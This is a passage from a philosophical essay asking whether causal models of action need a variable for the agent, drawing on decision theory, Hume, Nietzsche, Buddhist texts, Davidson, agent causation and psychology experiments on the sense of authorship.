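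The decision rule also prevents a loop in the graph. If the prediction depended on Ada's act, and her act depended on what she saw, each would depend on the other. Someone who one-boxed only when the box was empty would then falsify every prediction. This problem doesn't arise if the prediction is about how Ada would respond to a full box, because that depends on her rule.

A third case separates the rule from the algorithm. Two programs with the same source code play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Altering the compiled version of one program doesn't change the other, so a program that reasons as if it controls only its own physical rule will defect. MacDermott and colleagues think AI systems may often face such problems, partly because software can be copied exactly.

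*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) places the intervention on a variable that represents "a logical fact" about how the chooser's decision function behaves. Both programs run this function, so both acts are downstream of the variable. A program that treats itself as controlling the function's output will cooperate.

MacDermott and colleagues use these differences to sort six theories:

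| Theory | Operation on the graph | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential | Condition on the act and on what the chooser sees | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Intervene on the act, given what the chooser sees | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | The same, with logical instead of physical causation | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
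| Updateless evidential | Condition on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | Intervene on the rule | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | Intervene on the rule, with logical causation | One box | One box | Cooperate |

### What would it mean to set an algorithm's output?

It is unclear how anyone could set the algorithm node. To estimate the effect of an act, experimenters can find people similar to Ada and assign them acts at random, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignment. They can also assign decision rules at random, but nobody can make a given function return a different answer to the same input. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that functional decision theorists can't yet explain, even in principle, how a chooser would learn the probabilities she needs. That would take something like a formal theory of logical causation. Soares and Fallenstein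 (2015) had already written in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that it was "not yet obvious" how graphical models could capture some decision problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that philosophers also disagree about how to carry out ordinary causal interventions, and that their graphs are only one way to formalise the theory. This is a partial answer at best, because causal decision theorists can at least describe the experiment they would run.

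If the twin programs come from one file, we might model them without logical causation, because the file is an ordinary common cause and editing it changes both programs. But this doesn't work for two separately written programs that happen to compute the same function. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, instead supplements a causal network with non-causal knowledge, and also arrives at one-boxing.

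MacDermott and colleagues offer a more promising replacement that conditions on the decision rule instead of intervening on the algorithm. This updateless evidential theory needs only observations of how well agents with different rules do. It agrees with functional decision theory in all three cases in the table, and seems to differ only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute. If they are right, the algorithm node isn't needed to reach these choices, though a functional decision theorist may still want it to explain why the twin's cooperation should matter.

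### Which node is the chooser's?

None of these theories needs a variable for the actor. They place Ada's control in her act, intention, decision or rule, or in the output of an algorithm she runs. As with the umbrella, a stranger with the same rule and beliefs could take her place without changing any probability. Even Stern's ten people with free will differ from the other 90 only in what causes their acts, and a variable for the intention can represent that difference.

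Ada does have to know which act or rule in the graph is *hers*, and this can affect how she draws the graph. In the logical graph for the twin programs, MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from "my" rule to the twin's, explaining that they are modelling the situation from one agent's point of view. The twin would draw the arrow in the opposite direction. Both graphs describe the same pair of programs, and neither contains a node for the player who drew it.

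## Is the doer inferred from the deed?

Even people who leave the chooser out of their causal graphs hardly doubt that an act has an actor. Several philosophers explain this confidence by arguing that we observe only the act and add the actor ourselves. On this view, the actor is an imputed cause, meaning one that an observer, or the actor in hindsight, attributes to an event without observing it there.

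### Lightning and its flash

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the philosopher David Hume wrote that when he looked inward for his self, he found only particular perceptions, such as heat, cold, love or pain, and never anything that had them. He concluded that a person is a bundle of perceptions. A year later, in an appendix, he admitted that he couldn't explain what ties the bundle together.

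The German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg made a similar point about grammar in his notebooks of the 1790s. He wrote that we should say "it thinks", just as we say "it is lightning" (*es blitzt*), and that "I think" already claims too much. He added that assuming an "I" is a practical need, which is milder than calling it a mistake.

Friedrich Nietzsche also used lightning as an example in *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887). People say that lightning flashes, as if the lightning were one thing and the flash something it did. There is only one event, but people describe it first as a cause and then as that cause's effect. Nietzsche thought people make the same mistake about one another when they separate a strong man from his displays of strength, as though something behind the strength could choose whether to show it. He suggested that they do this in order to assign blame, since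 lambs can blame birds of prey for eating them only if the birds could have chosen to be lambs. In his view the doer is an addition to the deed, and the deed is everything. A year earlier, in *Beyond Good and Evil*, he had objected even to "it thinks", because the "it" is still a doer.

Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century Buddhist monk, reached a similar claim by a different route. In Ñāṇamoli's translation (1956) of the *Visuddhimagga*, his manual of meditation, he writes that there is suffering but nobody who suffers, doing but no doer, and a path but nobody who travels it. He says this holds "in the ultimate sense". Elsewhere he quotes older verses to the same effect, which Ānandajoti (2011), in *Emptiness in the Visuddhimagga*, translates as "There are just things that roll on". In the same chapter as the verse about doing, Buddhaghosa still counts the belief that actions have no moral effect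 among the errors that knowledge of the path prevents.

### From "inferred" to "unreal"

None of these writers gives a formal argument, and not all of them would accept every step, but their reasons combine into something like this:

1. When we examine an action, we find only events, such as movements, thoughts and feelings.
2. We do not find a doer in addition to these events.
3. So if we believe in a doer, we have inferred one.
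4. We would make this inference whether or not there was a doer, because grammar, habit or the wish to blame someone leads us to it.
5. The events are enough to explain the action.
6. So there is no doer.

The last step doesn't follow from the first three, because we can infer things that are real, as Ada does when she infers low air pressure from her barometer. Hume thought we infer every cause from the regular succession of events. On his view, if inferring a thing made it unreal, no cause would be real, including the umbrella that keeps Ada dry.

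The fourth premise weakens our reasons for believing in a doer, but it can't show that the belief is false. Someone who forecasts rain every day, whatever the weather, is still right on some days. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise. If the events explain everything, we have no reason to add a doer. But defenders of agent causation reject this premise, and the first four don't support it.

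The conclusion also depends on what "doer" means. Nietzsche's example works because "lightning" is another name for the flash. No experimenter could produce the lightning without the flash, so an arrow from one to the other would run from a variable to itself. But discharging the cloud beforehand would prevent the flash, so the cloud's electric charge is a cause of it, even though people have to infer the charge.

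Ada is more like the cloud than the lightning, because she exists even on mornings when she leaves her umbrella at home, and changing her beliefs about the weather changes what she does. Nietzsche could accept this, since a bird of prey also exists while it is asleep. He denies that behind the bird's drives there is a neutral something that could choose to be weak. In a causal model, that something would be an agent variable, and nobody has explained how to set it while leaving the bird's drives as they are. This seems a good reason to leave the variable out, but it is a different reason from the fact that we infer the doer from the deed.

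In a Buddhist discourse much older than Buddhaghosa, the Buddha warns against taking the denial too far. In the translation on Access to Insight, a brahmin tells him that there is no "self-doer" and no "other-doer". The Buddha answers that he has never heard such a view, and asks how someone who walks forward and back by himself could hold it. He then gets the brahmin to agree that there is such a thing as initiating an action, and asks whether we can discern beings who initiate. According to a translator's note there, the Buddha denied a permanent, independent self but still thought it meaningful to speak of someone who intends an action, carries it out and is responsible for it. On this reading, the doer exists but is nothing over and above the changing states of a living being. Buddhaghosa's phrase "in the ultimate sense" leaves room for the same distinction.

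### Authors and excuses

Imputation can also mean holding someone to account, which need not involve a hidden cause. Immanuel Kant used this sense in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where to impute an action is to judge that someone is its author, or free cause. He defined a person as a being to whom we can impute actions, unlike a mere thing.

Kant's rules for the results of an action show how far imputation can depart from a causal graph. If someone does what duty requires, we do not impute the results to them, good or bad. If someone does wrong, we impute the bad results. Suppose Ada borrows her neighbour's umbrella. If she returns it on the agreed day and he trips over it, we don't impute the fall to her. If she keeps it too long and he catches a chill in the rain, we impute the chill to her. In both cases, what Ada did affected whether he came to harm, so the difference in imputation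 comes from what she owed him.

In "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights" (1949), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that sentences such as "he did it" mainly serve to ascribe responsibility rather than to describe what happened, much as "this is yours" can confer a right. One of his reasons was that we can challenge such a sentence in two ways. If someone says "Smith hit her", we can dispute the facts, or we can accept that Smith's arm struck her but plead accident or self-defence. Hart called concepts that work like this defeasible. Similarly, a contract has its usual force unless someone shows fraud or duress.

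Peter Geach replied in "Ascriptivism" (1960) that we often use an action sentence without ascribing anything to anyone. Consider this argument:

- If Ada took the umbrella, the stand is empty.
- Ada took the umbrella.
- So the stand is empty.

The first line ascribes no responsibility to Ada, since it leaves open whether she took the umbrella. But the argument is valid only if "Ada took the umbrella" means the same in both lines. So the sentence's meaning can't be the act of ascribing responsibility, which happens at most in the second line. Hart later left the essay out of his book *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) and said he no longer thought its main claims defensible.

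Geach's objection refutes a claim about what such sentences mean, but it doesn't affect much of Hart's description. Excuses do affect whether we say that someone did something or that it merely happened to them. The truth of a sentence can also depend on rules. "Ada is to blame for the missing umbrella" can appear in an if-clause just as "Ada took the umbrella" can, even though inspecting the umbrella stand alone would not settle whether she is to blame. Similarly, umbrellas have owners even though ownership depends on rules.

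Ascribing an action to someone can also have effects. Whether Ada is to blame does not affect how the umbrella left the stand, because the blame comes afterwards. But if her neighbour thinks she took it, he may stop lending her things. A model that predicts what he will lend may therefore need a variable for whom he blames. That variable would represent his belief, which he could hold even if a gust of wind had carried off the umbrella.

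### A thought planted before a movement

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that people interpret the movements of animated objects in terms of desires, beliefs and intentions. Here the observers clearly supply the agents. Some psychologists think we come to see ourselves as agents by a similar process.

Theodor Ziehen suggested in 1899 that we treat the idea of ourselves as the cause of our actions because that idea so often comes to mind just before we act. Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), give the thought of the action this role instead. They begin with Hume's account of the will, on which we notice only that certain thoughts and movements regularly go together. They compare acting to looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move. If it moved each time, you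 would probably begin to feel that you were moving it. Three conditions produce this feeling:

- **Priority:** the thought comes shortly before the movement.
- **Consistency:** the thought matches the movement.
- **Exclusivity:** nothing else seems to have caused the movement.

In Nahmias's (2005) summary of the theory, an unconscious mechanism checks these conditions and infers that the thought caused the action. The inference could be wrong, because unconscious processes might produce both the thought and the movement, just as a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and a storm.

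To test the priority condition, Wegner and Wheatley seated each of 51 students opposite a confederate of the experimenters who posed as another participant. Both rested their fingertips on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 objects. Music played about every 30 seconds as a cue to stop the cursor. The participant then marked a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

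Participants also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a mild distraction. On most trials the confederate let the participant choose where to stop, but on four trials the confederate had secret instructions to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The participant heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it, with a different object for each timing.

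The average rating for these forced stops was 52, not far below the 56 for stops participants were free to make. Ratings were higher when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. This pattern was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the data have large gaps because the confederate couldn't always force the stop. Each timing has only 27 to 40 usable ratings, and only eight participants have usable ratings for all four.

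It is also unclear what the ratings measure. Participants were asked about intention, not causation. In interviews afterwards, they said they had often looked for the objects they heard named. Someone looking for the swan may really intend to stop there, so a high rating could be a correct report of an intention that had no effect. Participants also had their hands on the board and were helping to move it. They may have felt that their hands contributed to a joint action, which wouldn't require experiencing a *thought* as a cause.

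Wegner and Wheatley checked whether the words had influenced the participants' movements. On free trials, the cursor stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from an object whose name the participant had just heard. When the word referred to something not in the picture, the average was 7.83 centimetres, and the difference wasn't significant. In effect, the experimenters intervened on a thought and found no clear change in the action. But a participant could hear "swan" without intending to stop on the swan. If the experimenters had asked participants to stop there, most would presumably have tried. Wegner and Wheatley define voluntary action as behaviour that instruction or reinforcement can start or stop.

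They accept that the real and apparent causes of our actions probably agree some of the time, but they also call it an error to believe that our conscious thoughts cause our actions. Their experiment supports the first statement much better than the second, since arranging one mistake in an experiment doesn't show how often people are mistaken. Wegner later put the point more carefully, describing conscious will as "an indication that we think we have caused an action".

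Later experiments did not use the shared mouse. In one by Wegner, Betsy Sparrow and Lea Winerman (2004), participants looked in a mirror while someone standing behind them reached forward, so that this person's arms appeared where their own would be. Participants felt more control over the arms if they heard each instruction before the movement. In another, by Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Wegner (2005), either the participant or a computer could have stopped a moving square, and participants claimed more authorship if they had briefly seen beforehand where it would stop. These results make the priority condition more plausible, but neither experiment repeats the original one, and Wegner co-authored both.

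People can also make the opposite mistake and partly attribute their own actions to someone else. Wegner and Wheatley describe a study in which students placed their fingers under a confederate's on two answer keys and tried to sense which key the confederate wanted to press. The students heard easy yes-or-no questions and believed the confederate could hear them too, but the confederate heard nothing. The students pressed the keys themselves and answered correctly 87% of the time, yet they attributed 37% of the influence on the answers to the confederate.

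### Senders and readers

These studies concern whether someone did a thing at all. When two parties take part in the same event, people also distinguish the one that seems to act, the agent, from the one that seems to be acted upon, the patient. Mayrhofer and Waldmann, in *Agents and causes*, show that these roles don't always match cause and effect. When a pedestrian stops at a red light, the light is the cause, because changing the light changes what she does and not the other way round. But most people would see the pedestrian as the agent, since she notices the light and decides to stop.

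Mayrhofer and Waldmann separate the two distinctions with a story about aliens. When an alien named Gonz thinks of food, another named Murks usually thinks of food too. Some participants were told that Gonz *sends* the thought, others that Murks *reads* it. In the first experiment, 160 people imagined using a machine to implant a thought in one alien's head. Under both descriptions, they thought that a change in Gonz would affect Murks far more than a change in Murks would affect Gonz. So both groups agreed that the causal arrow runs from Gonz to Murks, whichever alien was described as the agent.

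Another 80 people judged which alien was more responsible when Gonz thought of food but Murks didn't. Of the 40 told that Murks was a reader, 33 chose Murks, while the 40 told that Gonz was a sender split evenly. People therefore put more blame on an alien when it was the agent, but only readers got most of the blame. Mayrhofer and Waldmann suggest that people may have thought of radios, where either the transmitter or the receiver can fail.

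An ordinary causal graph with an arrow from Gonz to each of several other aliens can't represent this difference. It has one number for how reliably each arrow works, which doesn't show where the faults lie. Mayrhofer and Waldmann add an error node on Gonz's side with an arrow to every other alien. When active, the node weakens Gonz's influence on all of them at once, whereas a fault in one of the other aliens affects only that alien. The model makes the error node strong if Gonz is the agent and weak if the others are.

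This matters for prediction. Suppose Gonz is thinking of food, and the other aliens never think of food for any other reason.

- **Gonz sends.** With probability 1/4, Gonz has a fault and nobody gets the thought. Otherwise, each alien gets it with probability 4/5, independently of the rest.
- **The others read.** Gonz has no faults, and each reader succeeds with probability 3/5, independently of the rest.

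Under either description, a given alien gets the thought with probability 3/4 × 4/5 = 3/5. Suppose Murks misses the thought. If Gonz is a sender, the probability of a fault in Gonz rises from 1/4 to (1/4) ÷ (2/5) = 5/8, so the next alien gets the thought with probability 3/8 × 4/5 = 3/10. If Murks is a reader, the failure gives no information about anyone else.

| What happened to Murks | Next alien's chance if Gonz sends | Next alien's chance if the others read |
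| --- | --- | --- |
| Murks got the thought | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| Murks missed the thought | 3/10 | 3/5 |

The sender column seems to violate the Markov condition, a standard assumption of causal graphs. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn nothing more about it from other variables, except those it affects. The violation disappears when the graph includes Gonz's fault, because the fault is a common cause of the other aliens' failures.

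Mayrhofer and Waldmann tested this prediction on 60 students, who estimated how often a third alien would share Gonz's thought when two others had or hadn't. In the sender version, the estimates fell clearly as more of the others missed the thought. In the reader version, they changed little and not significantly. A further experiment with 56 students, in which Gonz always had one of two thoughts, gave the same contrast. When 50 other students considered a chain of aliens, each passing the thought to the next, it made no difference whether the aliens sent or read. The model predicts this too, because each alien in a chain has its own error node. It didn't predict some other results, such as the students letting earlier aliens in the chain influence their estimates slightly, even when they knew what the alien just before the last was thinking.

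The experiments compare only two verbs, which may suggest different machinery as well as different agents. If "send" makes people imagine a transmitter that can break down, they have a reason to expect failures to occur together, whether or not they regard Gonz as an agent. The node that Mayrhofer and Waldmann add to their model of how people reason about aliens represents such a fault and isn't an agent variable. If the aliens were real, an observer could find out whether the fault was Gonz's by checking whether the failures occurred together, without deciding who counts as the agent.

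People also find agents, in this broad sense, even when they don't think anything is acting for a reason. In the theories that Mayrhofer and Waldmann build on, the wind is the agent when it moves a boat, and an aspirin is the agent when it relieves a headache. Peter White found that when one ball hits another, people attribute more force to the ball that was already moving. This is a mistake, because by Newton's third law the two balls exert equal forces on each other.

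### Who stopped the cursor?

We can call an imputation wrong only if we have another way to find out what happened. Wegner and Wheatley knew that the confederate had made the forced stops because they had written the confederate's instructions. If "the confederate did it" were just another imputation, no better founded than the participant's feeling, they could not have called that feeling an illusion.

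Their knowledge rested on ordinary causal facts. If the instructions had named the car instead of the swan, the confederate would have steered towards the car. Changing the word in the participant's headphones did not detectably change where the participant steered on free trials. These facts about instructions, intentions and hands are enough to say who stopped the cursor. A defender of agent causation would count the confederate as a further cause, and Nietzsche would deny this, but both would expect the cursor to stop on the swan and the participants to give the same ratings.

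## Do an agent's reasons do all of the agent's causal work?

On the event-causal theory, a person causes things only through her beliefs, desires and intentions, so facts like those that settled who stopped the cursor are always enough to settle who acted. Defenders of agent causation think this theory leaves out the person herself.

### Having a reason and acting on it

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) defends the event-causal theory with an argument he first published in 1963. He takes the reason for an action to be a pair of attitudes. The agent favours actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. For example, Ada's reason for taking the umbrella is that she wants to stay dry and believes that taking it will keep her dry.

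Many philosophers at the time agreed that such a pair makes sense of an action but denied that it causes the action. Davidson replies that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. Suppose the umbrella belongs to a friend, and Ada takes it only to return it. She still wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella would help, so both reasons justify taking it. But she takes it *because* of only one of them, and Davidson thinks his opponents can't explain this "because" without treating it as causal.

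They also argued that reasons can't cause actions, because a cause must be separate from its effect and we often describe an action by its reason. If a driver raises his arm to signal, we call the action "signalling". Davidson answers that we describe other events by their causes too. When we call an injury a burn, we say what caused it, but the heat and the injury are still separate events.

### The climber's grip

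Davidson himself found a serious problem for the theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. They have caused the movement they would justify, but he didn't let go intentionally. The event-causal theory therefore requires a movement to be caused "in the right way", but it is difficult to say what the right way is.

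In another case, which Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that the events must roughly follow the steps in the agent's reasoning. This explains why the man didn't kill his victim intentionally, since the pigs were no part of his plan. But it doesn't explain why the climber didn't loosen his hold intentionally, because that was the only step in his plan, and his hold did loosen. Davidson gave up hope of spelling out the right kind of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman thought this was a job for empirical science, while most later defenders of the theory have treated it as a philosophical problem and proposed solutions.

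A causal graph with one arrow from the climber's desire to his grip can't distinguish letting go from slipping, since removing the desire would prevent both. More detailed interventions can distinguish them. If the plan had been to let go with the left hand only, or after a count of ten, a climber in control would have done that, while an unnerved climber would probably have lost his grip with both hands at once. This test may not cover every case, because a machine that read his plan and moved his fingers for him would pass it. But it improves on the single arrow without adding a variable for the climber.

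E. J. Lowe thinks such cases arise from a deeper fault in the theory, which turns actions into things that merely happen to us. An agent-causal theorist can say that the climber's nerves, not the climber, loosened the grip. That verdict is right, but we still need facts about a climber's plan and nerves to tell whether it applies to him.

### The disappearing agent

The objection that the event-causal theory leaves out the agent is called the problem of the disappearing agent. In *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, Himmelreich traces it to A. I. Melden, who wrote in 1961 that an agent whose desires cause her conduct would be a "helpless victim" of what goes on inside her. Jennifer Hornsby argued in 2004 that no account of human agency can leave out human beings, so the standard story "is not a story of agency at all".

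J. David Velleman raised a related objection in 1992. Suppose Ada resents her neighbour, snaps at him, and later says that the resentment got the better of her. Her resentment caused the remark, but she disowns the resentment, and Velleman thinks an agent could disown any ordinary motive in this way. He concludes that causation by such motives doesn't amount to the agent taking part.

Velleman wants to avoid agent causation, so he proposes that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the agent's role. Ada can't easily disown this desire, because asking whether she has good reason to keep it would already be acting on it. Michael Bratman instead gives this role to a person's long-term policies about which desires to count as reasons, such as a policy of never treating anger as a reason to act. These policies help to unify a person's life over time.

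Both proposals fit easily into a causal model. The desire to act for reasons can vary in strength from day to day, and if it had been stronger that morning, Ada might have kept quiet. A model that predicts when she loses her temper may well need a variable for this desire. But that variable stands for one of her states, as the variables for her beliefs do.

Alfred Mele objects that a desire can't literally be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. He also thinks that a person who acts on a motive she disowns still takes part, though in a defective way, and suggests that the problem is a "shrinking" agent. This seems right, because Ada herself snapped at the neighbour, though she lacked self-control.

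### A cause that persists

Roderick Chisholm, Richard Taylor and Timothy O'Connor defended a more radical view, agent causation, which holds that the cause is the persisting agent herself. On O'Connor's view, an agent can start an action for no reason and without a prior intention. Taylor thought that if he himself caused something, no event or state distinct from him could be its real cause.

C. D. Broad objected in 1952 that a persisting thing can't explain why an action happens when it does. Suppose Ada takes her umbrella at eight o'clock. She also existed at seven, so her existence doesn't explain the timing. Her looking at the barometer just before eight would explain it, but that is an event rather than a persisting thing.

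One possible reply is that a cause needn't explain everything about its effect. The oxygen in a sealed room helps explain why a grill burns, though not why it lit at eight. Similarly, Ada might be a cause of the action while events determine its timing. On Randolph Clarke's 1993 theory, an agent's reasons cause her behaviour, and the agent causes her acting on those reasons rather than others. The look at the barometer could then explain why Ada acted at eight, and Ada herself would explain why her wish to stay dry prevailed over her dislike of carrying things.

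But Broad's question arises again, because Ada's wish prevailed at eight and not earlier. A defender may answer that a free choice has no further explanation. This answer is consistent, but it makes the added cause hard to distinguish from chance.

### Setting the agent apart from her states

The two sides disagree about what a causal model should contain. Suppose a model already has variables for Ada's beliefs and desires, and someone adds a variable A for Ada as the agent. Either A depends on her beliefs and desires by necessity or it doesn't.

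Suppose first that A does depend on them. For simplicity, let A be 1 if Ada expects rain and wants to stay dry, and 0 otherwise:

A = Expects rain × Wants to stay dry

The equation for A is a definition, so nobody can set A to 0 while Ada expects rain and wants to stay dry. The grill's equation for the flame looks similar, but it describes a mechanism that an intervention can replace.

Modellers normally put variables in the same model only if each can be set to any of its values, whatever values the others have. Andersen, in *Causal Modeling and the Efficacy of Action*, gives the example of kneading bread and making bread. Most cases of kneading bread are also cases of making bread, so a graph with both variables would count the same event twice and show a connection between them that isn't causal.

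A also fails Woodward's conditions on an intervention. The only way to change A is to change what Ada expects or wants, and these states already have their own arrows to the umbrella. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports that Woodward has proposed relaxing the conditions for variables that depend on others in this way, and that critics have objected that he would do so only to save causation between levels. Under the relaxed conditions, "set A to 0" would mean "change her expectation or her wish". A would then be a legitimate summary of Ada's states, but it would add no prediction to a model that already contains them.

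Suppose instead that A doesn't depend on her states, as O'Connor and Taylor would presumably say. It then satisfies the rule, but we again face the problem of how to change A while holding everything else about Ada fixed. If changing it affected how often she takes the umbrella, then two people with the same beliefs, desires and intentions would behave differently, and a defender would need evidence for that. If changing it made no difference, the variable would add nothing to the model. A defender can still say that agent causation isn't a relation between variables at all, so no causal model could represent it, but that means giving up the claim that such models need an agent variable.

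### Too many causes

Himmelreich compares the dispute with the exclusion problem in the philosophy of mind. Ada's neurons cause her arm to move, and so, it seems, does her belief that it will rain. If the belief is distinct from the neurons but depends on them, it is unclear what is left for it to cause. For agents, the problem consists of four claims that can't all be true:

- Mental states cause the results of actions.
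- Agents are distinct from their mental states and belong to a different level.
- Agents cause the results of actions.
- Distinct things at different levels never both cause the same result.

The last claim is the exclusion principle. Agent-causal theorists traditionally keep it and reject the first claim. Velleman rejects the second by identifying the agent with some of her attitudes. Others reject the third, or hold that agents and mental states are different kinds of causes, as Clarke seems to.

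Himmelreich thinks philosophers of action have paid too little attention to rejecting the exclusion principle. The principle is usually supported by cases of overdetermination, such as two people independently packing an umbrella for Ada when either would have been enough. Karen Bennett argues that causes at different levels aren't like this. Goldman likewise accepted in 1970 that an agent and her mental states may both cause an act.

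This seems the most natural response, since there is nothing odd about saying both that Ada took the umbrella and that her belief led her to take it. But even if both statements are true, it doesn't follow that Ada and her belief should both have nodes in the same graph, because the rule about setting variables independently still applies.

### Which level makes the difference?

Christian List and Peter Menzies offered a way of choosing between levels in 2009. In Himmelreich's summary, F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold:

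1. In every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
2. In every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose Ada expects rain one morning and takes the umbrella. Her brain is in a precise pattern, N1, but another pattern, N2, could have carried the same belief. These are the relevantly similar situations, including the actual one:

| Situation | Is Ada at home? | Does she expect rain? | Brain pattern | Umbrella |
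| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What actually happens | Yes | Yes | N1 | Taken |
| Slightly different neurons fire | Yes | Yes | N2 | Taken |
| The barometer reads high | Yes | No | N3 | Left |
| Ada is abroad and hasn't thought about the weather at home | No | No | N4 | Left |

We can now test three candidate causes:

| Candidate | Umbrella taken whenever it is present? | Umbrella left whenever it is absent? |
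| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern N1 | Yes | No, because of N2 |
| Ada's expecting rain | Yes | Yes |
| Ada's being at home | No, because of the high reading | Yes |

Only the expectation passes both tests. N1 is too specific, because Ada would have taken the umbrella without it. Her being at home is too general, because on some mornings she is at home and leaves the umbrella.

The lower-level cause can make the difference instead. If N2 made Ada's hand so unsteady that she left the umbrella behind, her expectation would fail the first test and N1 would pass both. A higher-level cause therefore makes the difference only when the lower-level details don't affect the outcome.

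Himmelreich suggests that an agent might be related to her mental states in the same way that the expectation is related to N1. This requires the result to follow in all the nearest situations where the agent is present, including some where she lacks the particular mental state. This pattern appears if we change the third row so that Ada carries the umbrella as a sunshade on dry days. Her expectation of rain then fails the second test, but her being at home passes both.

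But her *intention* to take the umbrella now passes both tests too, since she has it in the first three situations and lacks it in the fourth. To favour Ada over her intention, we would need a similar situation in which she takes the umbrella without intending to, which sounds more like absent-mindedness than a clear case of agency.

It is also unclear what the agent variable stands for. Himmelreich takes an agent at a given time to be a bundle of properties that includes her mental states, though he describes his answers on such points as speculative. If the bundle must include Ada's expectation of rain, it is at least as fragile as that expectation. If the variable can stand for any bundle that counts as Ada, the test only checks whether she is present.

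List and Menzies's conditions apply to candidates one at a time, so they don't require them all to appear in one graph. A modeller could use one node labelled "Ada" when the details of her states don't matter, as an economist might use one node for a household. That node would replace her states in the graph rather than appear alongside them as a further cause.

### Kneading, rising and turning left

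Andersen resists the whole translation because she thinks the parts of an action are connected by something other than causation. Following Michael Thompson, she points out that we often explain one action by a larger one. If someone asks why you are reaching into the cupboard, you can say that you are making bread. A person kneads dough and lets it rise because both are stages of making bread, not because kneading the dough causes her to let it rise. Making bread isn't a separate event that causes the stages either, since people make bread only by doing things like kneading.

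Andersen compares such explanations with mathematical ones. A mother can't divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children without cutting the fruit, and the reason is arithmetical, whatever causes are involved. Causation is a weaker connection than these, so Andersen thinks a modeller may safely treat stages of an action *as if* they were causally linked. Her Rationalization condition allows an arrow from an earlier action to a later one if both are means to the same end. The end, such as making bread, stays out of the graph so that kneading isn't counted twice, once on its own and once as part of making bread.

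Her main example is a car's turn signal, which lets other drivers predict that the car will turn. Suppose half the drivers at a junction plan to turn left. Of these, 9 in 10 signal left, and 1 in 10 of the other drivers signal left by mistake. If everyone drives as planned, the probability that a car signalling left will turn left is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. An arrow from the signal to the turn gives the right prediction.

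Suppose a faulty switch turns on the left signal and the driver doesn't notice. The probability of a left turn is still 0.5, but reading the same arrow causally gives 0.9. A graph with arrows from the driver's plan to both the signal and the turn gets both numbers right. Andersen could reply that a faulty switch isn't an action, so her condition doesn't apply. But then her arrow supports only predictions from seeing a signal, not from setting one.

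Davidson's "because" also poses a problem here. A woman might knead dough to calm down and then leave it to rise only because the phone rang. Both steps are suitable for making bread, but she took neither for that purpose. A plan that produces and guides the steps would explain how she differs from someone who takes them in order to make bread, and a plan is a state that the event-causal theory already includes.

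Andersen does identify something that causal graphs leave out. When a baker forgets the yeast, the graph shows that the loaf is flat but not that the baker made a mistake. An agent variable wouldn't fill this explanatory gap, and Andersen doesn't add one, since her extra arrows connect only actions.

### A law for the "I"

Ohmura and colleagues object because they want more causation, not less. In their view, if beliefs and desires cause actions, the "I" becomes unnecessary. They also criticise approaches that model agents from outside, including those of Kenton and colleagues and of McGregor and colleagues, for not showing what starts an action. They look for a mechanism by which a higher level of a system changes a lower one.

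They begin with a negative result. Let x be the lower-level state, such as the activity of neurons, and let X = b(x) be a higher-level feature that x completely determines. Suppose the next lower-level state depends on both:

x(t+1) = p(x(t), X(t))

Substituting b(x(t)) for X(t) gives

x(t+1) = p(x(t), b(x(t)))

which contains only x. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X is an epiphenomenon, meaning that it accompanies the lower level without causing anything, even if it helps us to make predictions.

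The algebra is correct, but the conclusion seems too strong. The algebra shows that a model with x doesn't also need X, as the rule about independent variables would lead us to expect, but not that X makes no difference. Ada's brain pattern determines whether she expects rain, so we could write a law for her neurons that never mentions the expectation. But the expectation passed both of List and Menzies's tests, and N1 didn't. The same algebra would also rule out temperature as a cause. Ohmura and colleagues accept that living things respond to features such as temperature and acidity, but set these aside because they lack autonomy.

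To avoid this result, they add a list of symbols that specifies an equation, and the lower level adjusts itself to reduce the difference between the equation's two sides. In a toy example, the function X multiplies a number by a, the function Y adds b to it, and the lower level controls a and b. Suppose a = 2 and b = 0, and the equation requires that applying X and Y in either order gives the same result. Both orders double the number, so nothing needs to change. If the list then changes to require that X and Y give the same result as each other, the two sides differ. For the number 1, X gives 2 and Y gives 1. The lower level can remove this difference by reducing a to 1, so changing the list leads to a change in the lower level.

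The list changes according to its own law, P, which doesn't depend on the lower level. Ohmura and colleagues identify P with the "I". They regard changes in the list as agent causation, and the effects of those changes on the lower level as causation by mental events.

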